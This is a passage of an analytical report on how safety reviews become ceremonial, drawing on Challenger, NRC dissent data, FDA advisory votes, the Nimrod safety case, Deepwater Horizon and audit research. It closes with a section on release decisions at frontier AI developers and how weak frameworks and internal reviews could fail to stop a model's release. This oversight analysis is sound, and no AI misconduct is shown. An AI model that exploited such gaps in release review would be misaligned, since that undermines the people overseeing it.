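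Twenty objections are too few to estimate the unanswered rate precisely. With five unanswered, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 to 47 percent, so the warehouse's owner would learn more from reading those five than from tracking the percentage.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed one dispute in enough detail to test what readers could learn from such a log. On January 27, 1986, crosswinds forced NASA to call off Challenger's launch, and managers aimed for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at that hour. Mulloy, the booster manager, testified to the Commission that nobody discussed the O-rings at a 2 p.m. meeting, where he reported that the boosters posed no constraint.

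One of Mulloy's staff had meanwhile asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern, and its engineers in Utah thought it was. Cold rubber is harder, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. The engineers trusted the secondary ring to take over only during about the first sixth of a second after ignition. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared sealing with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

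Thiokol first raised this with Marshall in a 5:45 p.m. call. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. He advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program. But Reinartz had heard only questions that needed study, and he later confirmed that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

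A second call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. More hot gas had got past a primary ring on that flight, in January 1985, than on any other. Someone replied that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when others asked him to.

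George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the case for flying and objected to creating a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster program at Thiokol, said he could not recommend launching. He then asked for five minutes off the line.

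During the half-hour break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs of soot from earlier flights, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. Lund later testified that they had tried and failed to prove the motor wouldn't work.

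At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster sent it by fax. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended, and the NASA managers there told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

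Soon afterward, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and the two sides had resolved it. Lucas, who was outside the launch chain of command, told neither Aldrich nor Moore, who headed it. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. and broke up shortly afterward, killing its crew of seven.

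The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. There is clearer evidence that the dispute was not passed upward than there is of anyone's motive. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the launch site director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

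### What the log would have shown

If someone had kept a dissent log that night, its entry would have looked roughly like this when the call ended:

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objection | Do not launch below 53°F, because cold slows the seals |
| Answer | Fax from Thiokol's managers recommending launch |
| Objectors' view of the answer | Boisjoly and Thompson still opposed, and nobody had polled them |
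| Highest level reached in the launch chain | Reinartz, two levels below Moore |
| Change to the plan | None |

The dissent-bypass rate alone might not have revealed the problem, because the fax was a written answer and the managers had reasons for it. They considered the temperature data inconclusive, believed the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and expected the secondary ring to seal if the primary one failed. A clerk would probably have recorded the objection as answered. The objectors' continued opposition and the level the dispute reached are the two entries that reveal the problem.

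They would have done so only if the log had a rule that only the person who raised an objection could withdraw it. Thiokol had objected as a company, through Lund. When the company changed its position, Marshall's managers treated the matter as closed, and Lucas believed that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. He testified that he would have objected himself had he known how many engineers opposed the flight. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F. People may overestimate their own caution after an accident, but neither man knew before the launch how many engineers opposed it.

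Mulloy maintained that the dispute belonged at his level because no launch rule had been broken and Thiokol had settled it. Aldrich replied that the program required managers to report critical problems to him and on to Moore. Under such a rule, a manager who sincerely thinks a problem is minor can decide not to report it. If a log automatically sends every unresolved objection to the final decision-maker, no manager has to judge which ones are serious enough to report.

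A different objection did reach Aldrich that morning, but it was hard to act on. Managers at Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, concluded that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly. Their representative told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". A NASA engineering director didn't take this as a refusal, because Rockwell's refusals normally sounded different. The Presidential Commission found the recommendation ambiguous, but it also criticized NASA's response and found that the ice did not cause the accident. Each log entry should therefore include a plain "go" or "do not go" along with the reasons.

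The log shouldn't require proof. Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could say no more than that the cold was "away from goodness", and some testers of a 2025 ChatGPT update had only doubts. If an entry requires a measurement, concerns like these won't be recorded.

### The Starliner investigation

NASA's own account of the failure of Boeing's Starliner capsule is much less specific about dissent. In 2024, the capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. After technical trouble, it returned empty that September, and the astronauts came home in another company's spacecraft the following March. In February 2025, NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the technical, organizational and cultural causes. The team found hardware failures and gaps in testing, but also "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns".

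In February 2026, NASA released the 311-page report and classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that the most troubling failure was "decision-making and leadership", according to *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*. Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) reports that the investigators also described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct.

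These are serious findings about the setting in which engineers had to speak up, but "cultural breakdown" can mean anything from shouting in meetings to burying a warning. The term doesn't establish that anyone bypassed an objection as Marshall's managers did in 1986, and Starliner's return without its crew suggests that caution prevailed in at least one decision. To judge how NASA handled dissent over Starliner, we would need to know who objected, who answered, and who knew before the decision, as we do from the Challenger testimony.

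### When nobody objects

When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, he heard no objections, although at least three people who had argued against launching were at the sites on the call. A log of only that moment would have shown a unanimous review.

A low count can mean that there is little to object to, or that people have stopped speaking. The count can't distinguish the two, so it needs a comparison with what people say when speaking costs them less. One way is to take a private vote before discussion begins and compare it with what people say aloud:

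silence gap = share opposed in the private vote − share who object openly

If four of ten mechanics vote against using a truck but only one speaks up at the meeting, the gap between votes and spoken objections is 30 percentage points. About ten engineers took part in Thiokol's discussion off the conference line. Boisjoly said that none of them spoke in favor of launching, but that some later said they would have supported the decision to launch. A secret ballot before the managers gave their views would have shown how many opposed it. In a group that small, though, a single vote against may be easy to trace.

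Anonymous surveys reach people who aren't asked to vote. They work best when they ask about events, such as whether the employee had a safety concern in the past year and kept it to herself. Exit interviews can reach people who have less to fear because they have already decided to leave, but these interviews come late. They may also overrepresent people with grievances, so a concern that several departing employees describe independently deserves more weight than one bitter account.

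### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is one of the few organizations that publish figures on internal dissent. An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already taken can file a differing professional opinion. Normally a panel investigates and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can nominate one member of the panel. A separate process, called non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft.

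Employees rarely use either one. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year, at an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions annually. It had decided 24 of them, and an employee had withdrawn one. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that by 2026 staff used the two routes a combined total of about ten times a year or less.

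Surveys give some idea of why there were so few filings. In 2014, 15 percent of staff said they would be unwilling to file. If those people had concerns as often as everyone else, their willingness to file would have raised the total from 28 to only about 33. The shortfall could be larger, because the unwilling may include the people with the most to report, and it is easier to claim willingness in a survey than to challenge one's boss. Eighteen percent of staff thought that filing could affect their careers and 46 percent were unsure, so only about a third weren't worried.

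Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, obtained an internal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study of reprisals. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in a 2015 survey 68 percent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. These agency-wide surveys typically had response rates near 80 percent, so they are better evidence than the surveys of people who had filed objections. In the 2016 survey of filers, 100 percent said they had suffered negative consequences, but Lochbaum concedes that this could be a single person.

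An earlier survey of filers was far more favorable. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC had sent the survey only to the 12 filers who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left in frustration. Exit interviews could have collected their views.

UCS's *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two panels that sided with the employee who objected. One found that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia plant. The other found that the NRC had penalized the Cooper plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule, so the employee in that case thought the agency was too strict. Two cases don't give a success rate, and the NRC would have struggled to calculate one. When Harrison (2018) reviewed both routes for the NRC in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, the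 agency's tracking systems had data that could confirm complaints about delay, but none on the other concerns staff had raised. NASA, the aviation regulator and the drug regulator measured their own dissent programs only through surveys.

An answer to an objection can arrive after the decision has taken effect. UCS's *NRC's Decision Making* describes a reactor that had lost one of its emergency generators. Its license allowed it to run for ten days in that condition, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62 over formal objections from its own staff. The agency's target for resolving a differing professional opinion used to be 135 business days, or about six months, so a dispute of this kind could outlast the risk it was about. Harrison also notes that a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign a draft before anyone had finished evaluating the objection to it. A dissent log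 should record the dates of the decision and the answer, and count an answer that came after the decision as a bypass.

In March 2026, the NRC cut its target time for handling differing professional opinions to between 11 and 21 business days. Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already addressed the same issue. Two trials of the faster process, both on draft documents, took an average of 7.5 days, compared with 59 in the past. Faster answers could come while objections are still relevant, but they could also be more superficial. Nuclear News quotes the agency's executive director for operations as saying that the reviews will be as thorough as before. Comparing the share of objections that lead to a change before and after the reform would be a fairer test of it than the number of days.

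### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on some new drugs before it decides whether to approve them. The votes are public and don't bind the agency, so a vote against approval is an objection whose outcome anyone can check. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA did. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 cases, or 88 percent.

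An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found somewhat more disagreement. The FDA departed from its committees' advice in 22 percent of cases between 2008 and 2015, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues' data show how much these results depend on the years counted. The table covers votes on new drugs.

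| Date of the count | Approved after a vote against | Not approved after a vote in favor |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 8 of 66 | 22 of 149 |
| November 2022 | 20 of 60 | 5 of 147 |

After one year, most disagreements were cases where the FDA had held back a drug that its advisers supported. By November 2022, four fifths were cases where it had approved a drug that they opposed. (The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.) The FDA had kept approving drugs from both groups without becoming more permissive, but the drugs that the committees had opposed took longer, with a median of 700 days between vote and approval.

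An approval can bypass a safety check only if advisers voted against it. The FDA gave approval after 20 of 60 such votes, so the dissent-bypass rate is at most one third, and probably well below that. Many of the approvals came years later, when the company may have had new evidence, and the FDA may have explained others in writing. The approvals of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, look more like real overrulings. Advisers voted to delay a decision until trial results arrived, and the FDA approved both drugs without waiting. When advisers asked for the same delay on a new use of another cancer drug, pembrolizumab, the FDA waited, so that objection changed the decision.

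The FDA could have settled many of the doubtful cases by holding a second committee vote. It eventually approved 26 new drugs that a committee had voted against, but took only six of them back for another vote. All six passed. This suggests new evidence can answer an objection, though the agency may have chosen drugs it expected to pass.

The FDA went against its advisers in three of 26 votes on safety measures for drugs already on sale, each time by declining to take a step they had recommended. BioWorld, however, reports that the agency went against 48 percent of safety votes from 2008 to 2015, again mostly by not acting.

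High agreement doesn't show that the committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may be predicting what the agency already intends to do, or that the agency may organize a meeting to favor the result it wants. The FDA has also held fewer committee meetings, down from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. Fewer votes mean fewer recorded objections, even if the experts would have objected to drugs they were never asked about.

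### When overruling an objection is fair

Many managers would object to any measure that treats overruling advice as a failure. They have to choose between conflicting opinions, and Boisjoly himself told the Presidential Commission that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer's view and then decide. Advisers are sometimes wrong, and a manager who always deferred to them would give the most cautious one a veto. On this view, an overruled objection counts against a check only if nobody answered it or the decision-maker never heard about it.

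This is largely right, and it is why the dissent-bypass rate leaves out objections that received a reasoned answer. But it overstates what a reasoned answer shows. The NRC's procedures require a written rationale for every decision on a differing professional opinion, so its dissent-bypass rate should be close to zero even if no objection ever succeeds. The managers Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep its dissent programs even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a respectable reason to keep the programs, but if they never changed a decision, they would be ceremonial as safety checks.

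The share of objections that lead to a change should therefore be reported with the dissent-bypass rate. In the warehouse, it is eight of 20, or 40 percent. No particular share is correct, since good decisions attract few sound objections. The last column of the log helps in judging the manager's answers to the objections she overruled. If three of the 12 trucks that went out over an objection later failed in the way the objector had described, compared with 2 percent of trucks in general, her answers were poor, however carefully she wrote them. This comparison takes years when failures are rare, and one disaster would not prove that the other overruled objections were right.

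It is much quicker to test whether an objection reached the right person. The commission's chairman asked NASA's senior officials what they had known, but only after the accident. Before any launch or release, someone could ask the final decision-maker the same question and have them state the strongest objection in their own words. The questioner needs a copy of the log, because an official who has never heard of an objection can honestly answer that there were none.

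## Accidents after a safety review was passed

A decision-maker who has every signature and knows of no objection can still approve something that kills people. After such an accident, investigators can read the drafts, question everyone who signed and compare the review's conclusion with what happened. Ordinary reviews almost never get that much scrutiny. Two inquiries, into accidents on a British military aircraft and an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, are detailed enough to show how a fatal fault got through a review that formally passed.

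### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment in the fuselage and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

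By then the aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the British military had introduced safety cases only in 2002, and the Nimrod's took four years to produce. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, which consisted largely of listing and assessing the hazards, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

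BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Between 40 and 70 percent still needed work, depending on how far those groups overlapped. Haddon-Cave found that the company nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished.

The project team signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of them. Either could have found the problem by counting the open entries.

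The hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was listed but wrongly rated as tolerable. Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that someone had made a mistake in the hazard assessment, which could have identified the danger. He said the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if his team had known in 2004 what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Haddon-Cave was harsher, calling the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident and finding that the people who prepared it had wasted that opportunity.

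He traced much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To people who believed this, the safety case could only confirm that the aircraft was safe, so an open hazard looked like unfinished paperwork. They had little reason to inspect the aircraft again or delay the handover.

By the rule of 3 ÷ n, a fleet that has gone 30 years without a particular kind of fire could still have up to about a 10 percent chance of one each year. The aircraft also changed when the RAF permanently fitted in-flight refueling equipment in about 1989, so the earlier years are no evidence about the risks it brought.

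Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had been warnings, but they alarmed nobody, according to Haddon-Cave's speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales. He called this the normalization of deviance, a term he borrowed from Vaughan. In November 2004, a few months after the handover, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

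He also blamed conditions at the Ministry of Defence, which was under severe financial pressure while repeatedly reorganizing. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of his review, reports that the ministry's logistics organization had a goal of cutting its output costs by 20 percent between 2000 and 2006. These conditions may help explain why overstretched staff accepted a contractor's word, but they are hard to use as a warning sign, since many organizations cut costs and reorganize without such an accident.

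BAE Systems accepted in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) that it had failed to follow its own procedures properly during the safety review, and it apologized unreservedly.

Haddon-Cave later listed what had gone wrong with military safety cases in general, including obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, "audits of process only" and "prior assumptions of safety". He called the result "paper safety" (Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and Safety Cases*). He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", which avoids putting the desired conclusion in the title. He also wanted them to be short, written in-house and easy to understand. A short document is easier to read before signing, but renaming it does little if the signatories still don't read it.

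### Two gauges on the Deepwater Horizon

The Nimrod's reviewers failed to examine a hazard properly. On the Deepwater Horizon, a test produced a clear warning, but the people running it convinced themselves it was false.

On April 20, 2010, the rig's crew was preparing to leave Macondo, a newly drilled BP well that another rig was to bring into production later. The weight of the drilling mud in the well had helped hold back the oil and gas. Before removing much of that mud, the crew had to find out whether the cement at the bottom would hold without it.

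A negative-pressure test checks a well's cement by reducing the pressure inside the well. The crew replaces some of the heavy mud with lighter seawater, closes a rubber seal around the drill pipe and releases the remaining pressure at the top. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is probably getting in.

The first test, at about 5 p.m., showed significant pressure discrepancies. James Dupree, BP's senior vice president for the Gulf of Mexico, later told congressional staff that the result was "not satisfactory" and "inconclusive", according to a committee memo quoted in emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010). In another test, the gauge on the drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch, but the gauges showed zero on the kill and choke lines, which are narrower pipes that run from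 the rig to the equipment on the seabed. Dupree also considered this result unsatisfactory.

The two readings could not both have been accurate measurements of the same well. For each pipe,

pressure at the gauge = pressure in the well − pressure from the weight of fluid in the pipe

The drill pipe and the kill line were both supposed to be full of seawater and connected to the same space below the seal. They should therefore have shown the same pressure, according to a witness whose testimony appears in *Appendix G*, published by the US offshore safety regulator, BSEE. A difference of 1,400 pounds per square inch meant that something was wrong with the setup, such as a blockage or heavier fluid in the kill line. The kill line's zero reading was the less trustworthy of the two, because a blocked line could show zero whatever the pressure in the well.

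The crew accepted the reading of zero on the kill line. BP's plan called for a test on that line, so using its gauge wasn't suspicious in itself. But the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi, and the crew needed an explanation to dismiss that reading.

People explained the pressure in the drill pipe as a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on the closed rubber seal and squeezed the fluid below it. If that had happened, the kill line should have shown the extra pressure too, because it opened into the same fluid. Its gauge read zero, which was evidence against the explanation people used to justify relying on that gauge.

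Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the presidential commission on the spill, found that BP's managers on the rig had accepted "facially implausible explanations", according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. Less than a week after the blowout, one of those managers emailed senior engineers that he still believed in the bladder effect. BP's vice president for drilling and completions replied with a string of question marks.

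The crew went on replacing mud with seawater. That night, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history.

The test had correctly indicated a problem, and people had overridden it. The Oil Spill Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* describes why it was easy to override. Neither government rules nor industry standards specified how to run or interpret the test. BP had also decided that morning that the cement job had gone well and sent home a team of contractors who could have evaluated the cement.

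It might have been enough to have a written rule that the test fails if any gauge connected to the well shows unexplained pressure. Continuing at 1,400 psi would then have required a waiver, so someone off the rig would have seen the reading. The vice president's reply suggests that at least one senior person would have balked at the explanation, though he replied after the blowout.

### What audits ask organizations to fix

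Safety audits are supposed to catch reviews that have decayed in this way. Someone from outside the daily work examines whether an organization's safety arrangements are in place and, ideally, whether they work. *Audit masquerade* (2024), by Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, studies the corrections that result from such audits. It covers 327 corrective actions, according to the show notes of The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research.

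Hutchinson and his colleagues studied one large organization's internal audit reports to see what auditors examined and what they asked people to change. Hutchinson described the results to Kell in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*. Even audits meant to cover the most critical controls "virtually never" dealt directly with a source of harm. Auditors examined the vehicle management plan if the danger was being crushed by a vehicle, or the permit for working at heights if it was a fall. They seldom looked at how people were working near the machines or the edge, and the corrections they asked for were often superficial.

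Hutchinson thinks audits probably do more good than harm overall, and that they are good at establishing that a plan exists and that someone signed it recently. The problem arises when a board assumes that an audit also tested whether the plan works. He suggests asking the directors what they think their audits do, then checking whether the audits do it.

His example of a plan that reassured people without protecting them is the ventilation plan at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The plan appeared to follow the best international standards and contained sensible controls, but it could not work in practice. A manager who knew the plan existed had less reason to worry about gas.

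Some documents mainly let work proceed. For instance, a client may not let a construction company start work until it submits an emergency plan. Writing the plan might make the company better at handling emergencies, but work can start whether or not it does. Hutchinson and his colleagues call such documents enabling devices, an example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

The evidence comes from one organization, which may not resemble others, and Hutchinson admits that he began the research angry at an auditor who had diagnosed "cultural issues" after a few hours on site. He has since interviewed auditors and become more sympathetic. They told him that they often get only two days on site and don't know the work well. Companies choose what auditors see and sometimes stop work for the day of the visit. Several auditors were as critical of auditing as he was.

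For *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, Hutchinson went through thousands of accident reports, including every investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board. Only about 58 used the word "audit" directly, which is less than 3 percent even if "thousands" means just two thousand. The researchers then analyzed what such reports said would have happened if an audit had been different.

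The small number is hard to interpret, as Hutchinson acknowledges. Audits may have played no part in the other accidents, or the investigators may not have thought to ask about them. The counterfactuals are also hard to interpret. An investigator's statement that a better audit would have found the fault is good evidence of what the investigator believes about audits, but nobody can test whether it is true.

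Once a review finds the right fault, someone also has to fix it. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* describes audit reports with empty columns for who should act, by when, and whether they have done so. It gives the example of a 2016 New Jersey Transit train crash, before which some audit actions had not been completed. A proper follow-up would check the equipment, because otherwise the person responsible can close the action just by entering a date.

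### Signs that were visible beforehand

The two accidents share four signs with each other or with the audits, and an outsider could have checked for all four before anyone was hurt.

| Sign | Nimrod | Deepwater Horizon | How to look for it in a current review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People had settled the conclusion beforehand | They believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" | BP had already judged the cement job a success | Ask what result would lead to a refusal, before the work starts |
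| Open items did not delay approval | At least 40 percent of hazards were open at handover | The crew moved on with an unexplained 1,400 on one gauge | Count what is unresolved on the day of approval |
| People explained away an anomaly | Fuel leaks came to seem normal | The bladder effect | Ask what else the explanation predicts, and check it |
| The review changed documents and not equipment | The fire hazard was rated tolerable and the hot pipe stayed as it was | The crew repeated the test and did not repair the cement | Sort the findings by what they changed |

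The first sign is the hardest to establish, because most engineers who submit a design for review expect it to pass, and most are right. Their confidence is a problem only when they can't name a result that would change their minds, which is a mark of probative blindness.

Open items are much easier to count:

unresolved share at approval = items still open when the approver signs ÷ all items listed

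Some open items are harmless, such as a missing page number, and others can wait under a proper waiver. So a high share of open items is a reason to read them, starting with those that could kill someone. A share of zero is also somewhat suspicious if most of the items were closed in the last few days before the deadline. The reviewers may have worked late to resolve them, or they may have just changed their status from "open" to "tolerable".

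An explanation for an anomaly should predict something besides the anomaly. The bladder effect predicted pressure on the kill line, which the crew could check on a gauge. On the Nimrod, anyone who thought old fuel leaks were harmless could have checked where leaked fuel would run and what it would touch. Neither test required knowing that an accident was coming. People often skip such tests because an explanation that lets work continue feels complete as soon as someone offers it.

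For the last sign, an organization can calculate

paper share = corrective actions that change only documents ÷ all corrective actions

Changing a document is sometimes the right remedy. If a chart gives the wrong dose of a drug, correcting the chart removes the danger. The share of actions that only change documents is more informative when an analyst calculates it separately for the most serious hazards. If a warehouse audit leads to ten actions about forklift collisions and all ten revise the traffic plan, pedestrians are no safer until drivers change their routes or someone moves the barriers. But managers who know that this share is being measured could buy equipment that nobody needs.

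### Hindsight and the missing comparison

These signs come from accidents whose outcomes are already known. An investigator knows which of the hundreds of hazards mattered and can trace it back through the files. The project team in 2004 had a long list, and nothing on it marked the hazard that would kill 14 people. Dekker (2002) warned investigators against judging people by what we now know they should have done, and proposed reconstructing why their actions made sense at the time.

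Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that advises companies on learning from incidents, similarly criticizes counterfactuals because analysts who concentrate on what people failed to do study an imaginary system and ignore why the real one behaved as it did. On the rig, for example, "they should have believed the drill pipe" does not explain why they didn't. It is more useful to know that the crew had no written criterion for failure and expected the cement to be good, because other crews may be in the same position.

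This criticism is right about explanation but doesn't excuse every failure. QinetiQ could have read the reports it was advising on without foreseeing a fire, and the open hazards were visible without hindsight. A fair test is whether a careful reviewer would have objected using only the information available on the day of approval. By that standard, the unread reports, the open hazards and the two gauges remain damning, while the single misrated hazard is less so.

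A bigger problem is that accident reports cover only cases that ended badly, so they can show how often a sign came before an accident but not how often the same sign appeared and no accident followed. Hutchinson told Kell that the conditions investigators find after a disaster are present every day for years beforehand and remain in some form afterward.

According to the Audit Reform Lab, financial auditors gave no warning about a company's survival in three of four audit reports that preceded a bankruptcy, so their sensitivity was about 25 percent. That is poor, but judging how informative a warning is also requires knowing how often auditors warned about companies that survived. A warning would raise the estimated odds of bankruptcy by a factor of 25 if auditors warned about only one in 100 survivors, but it would be useless if they warned about a quarter of them.

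The same arithmetic applies to signs of a ceremonial review. Suppose one approved system in 1,000 later has a fatal accident, and investigators find open items in 80 percent of the accident cases. Whether open items indicate a higher risk of an accident depends on how often they are also found in systems that never had one.

| Accident-free reviews with the same sign | Accidents per 1,000 reviews with the sign | Accidents per 1,000 reviews without it |
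|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the sign has no predictive value, although four out of five accident reports would mention it. Even in the bottom row, 996 of every 1,000 reviews with the sign lead to no accident, so the sign would justify a closer look but not a prediction of an accident.

Haddon-Cave's own findings suggest the signs were common. He concluded that the military's whole safety case regime had lost its way, yet most of the aircraft it covered never caught fire. Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, argues that weak auditing may help explain why New Zealand's workers die on the job at about twice the Australian rate. But New Zealand based its safety law on Australia's, and many of the audit criticisms she cites come from Australian research. Different industries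 or different enforcement could easily explain the gap.

A case-control study would supply the missing comparison. For each accident, researchers would pick one or more systems of the same type and age that had passed a similar review in the same period but had no later accident. They would collect only documents written before the accident date and remove anything that revealed the outcome. People who didn't know which systems had accidents would then score each file for the four signs.

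Such a study needs far fewer accidents than a comparison of harm rates, because researchers start with accidents that have already happened. By the sample-size formula used for outcome studies, about 36 accidents and 36 comparison cases would be enough to detect the difference if a sign appeared in 80 percent of the accident files and 50 percent of the comparison files. If it appeared in 70 percent of the comparison files instead, the study would need about 290 of each.

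The main difficulty would be getting equally good records for the accidents and the uneventful reviews. A public inquiry can obtain emails and question witnesses for months, while an uneventful review may leave only a signed form. If researchers used everything an inquiry had uncovered, the accident cases would show more signs because someone had searched harder. Researchers would have to limit both groups to records that every review produces, such as the hazard log, the test results and the list of actions. Scorers might also recognize a famous accident from its technical details, so lesser-known accidents would make better cases.

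Selecting cases that ended in accidents weakens the claim that these signs predict accidents more than it weakens the claim that they reveal a ceremonial check. If a regulator's files showed that half of all aircraft were approved with serious hazards unresolved, open hazards would be a poor predictor of which aircraft will crash, but they would suggest that the approval step was stopping very little. To test this, the regulator could count how often it delayed or refused approval in the reviews with the most serious open items.

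## Release decisions at AI developers

Outsiders seldom get a count of how often AI models were delayed or refused release, because the company that builds a model usually also reviews it and decides whether to release it. An aircraft regulator, by contrast, can count how often it delayed or refused approval. This section covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

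### From capability tests to a published report

A release decision at an AI company usually has five steps. Staff first test what the model can do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, a public policy on catastrophic risks. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. An internal group reviews the evidence, and an executive or committee makes the final decision. The company also publishes a report on the model, often called a system card or model card.

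Each step could become ceremonial, and each would then leave different traces.

| Step | What an outsider might notice | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Very little time between the finished model and its launch | Automated tests are fast |
| Written thresholds | The company changes a limit just before a model would exceed it | The old limit was badly designed |
| Internal review | Nobody can name a model that the review delayed or changed | The company keeps such cases secret |
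| Final decision | Nobody outside knows who has the power to refuse | The company knows but hasn't published it |
| Published report | The report comes out after the launch | Writing it took longer than the tests |

None of these signs is proof by itself. As with approval prompts in coding tools, a long run of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewers were paying attention.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

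A threshold can stop a release only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve substantially by copying their competitors.

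Many of the low scores came from vague wording. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. A company can't break a promise to consider something, so its waiver count would be zero whatever it released.

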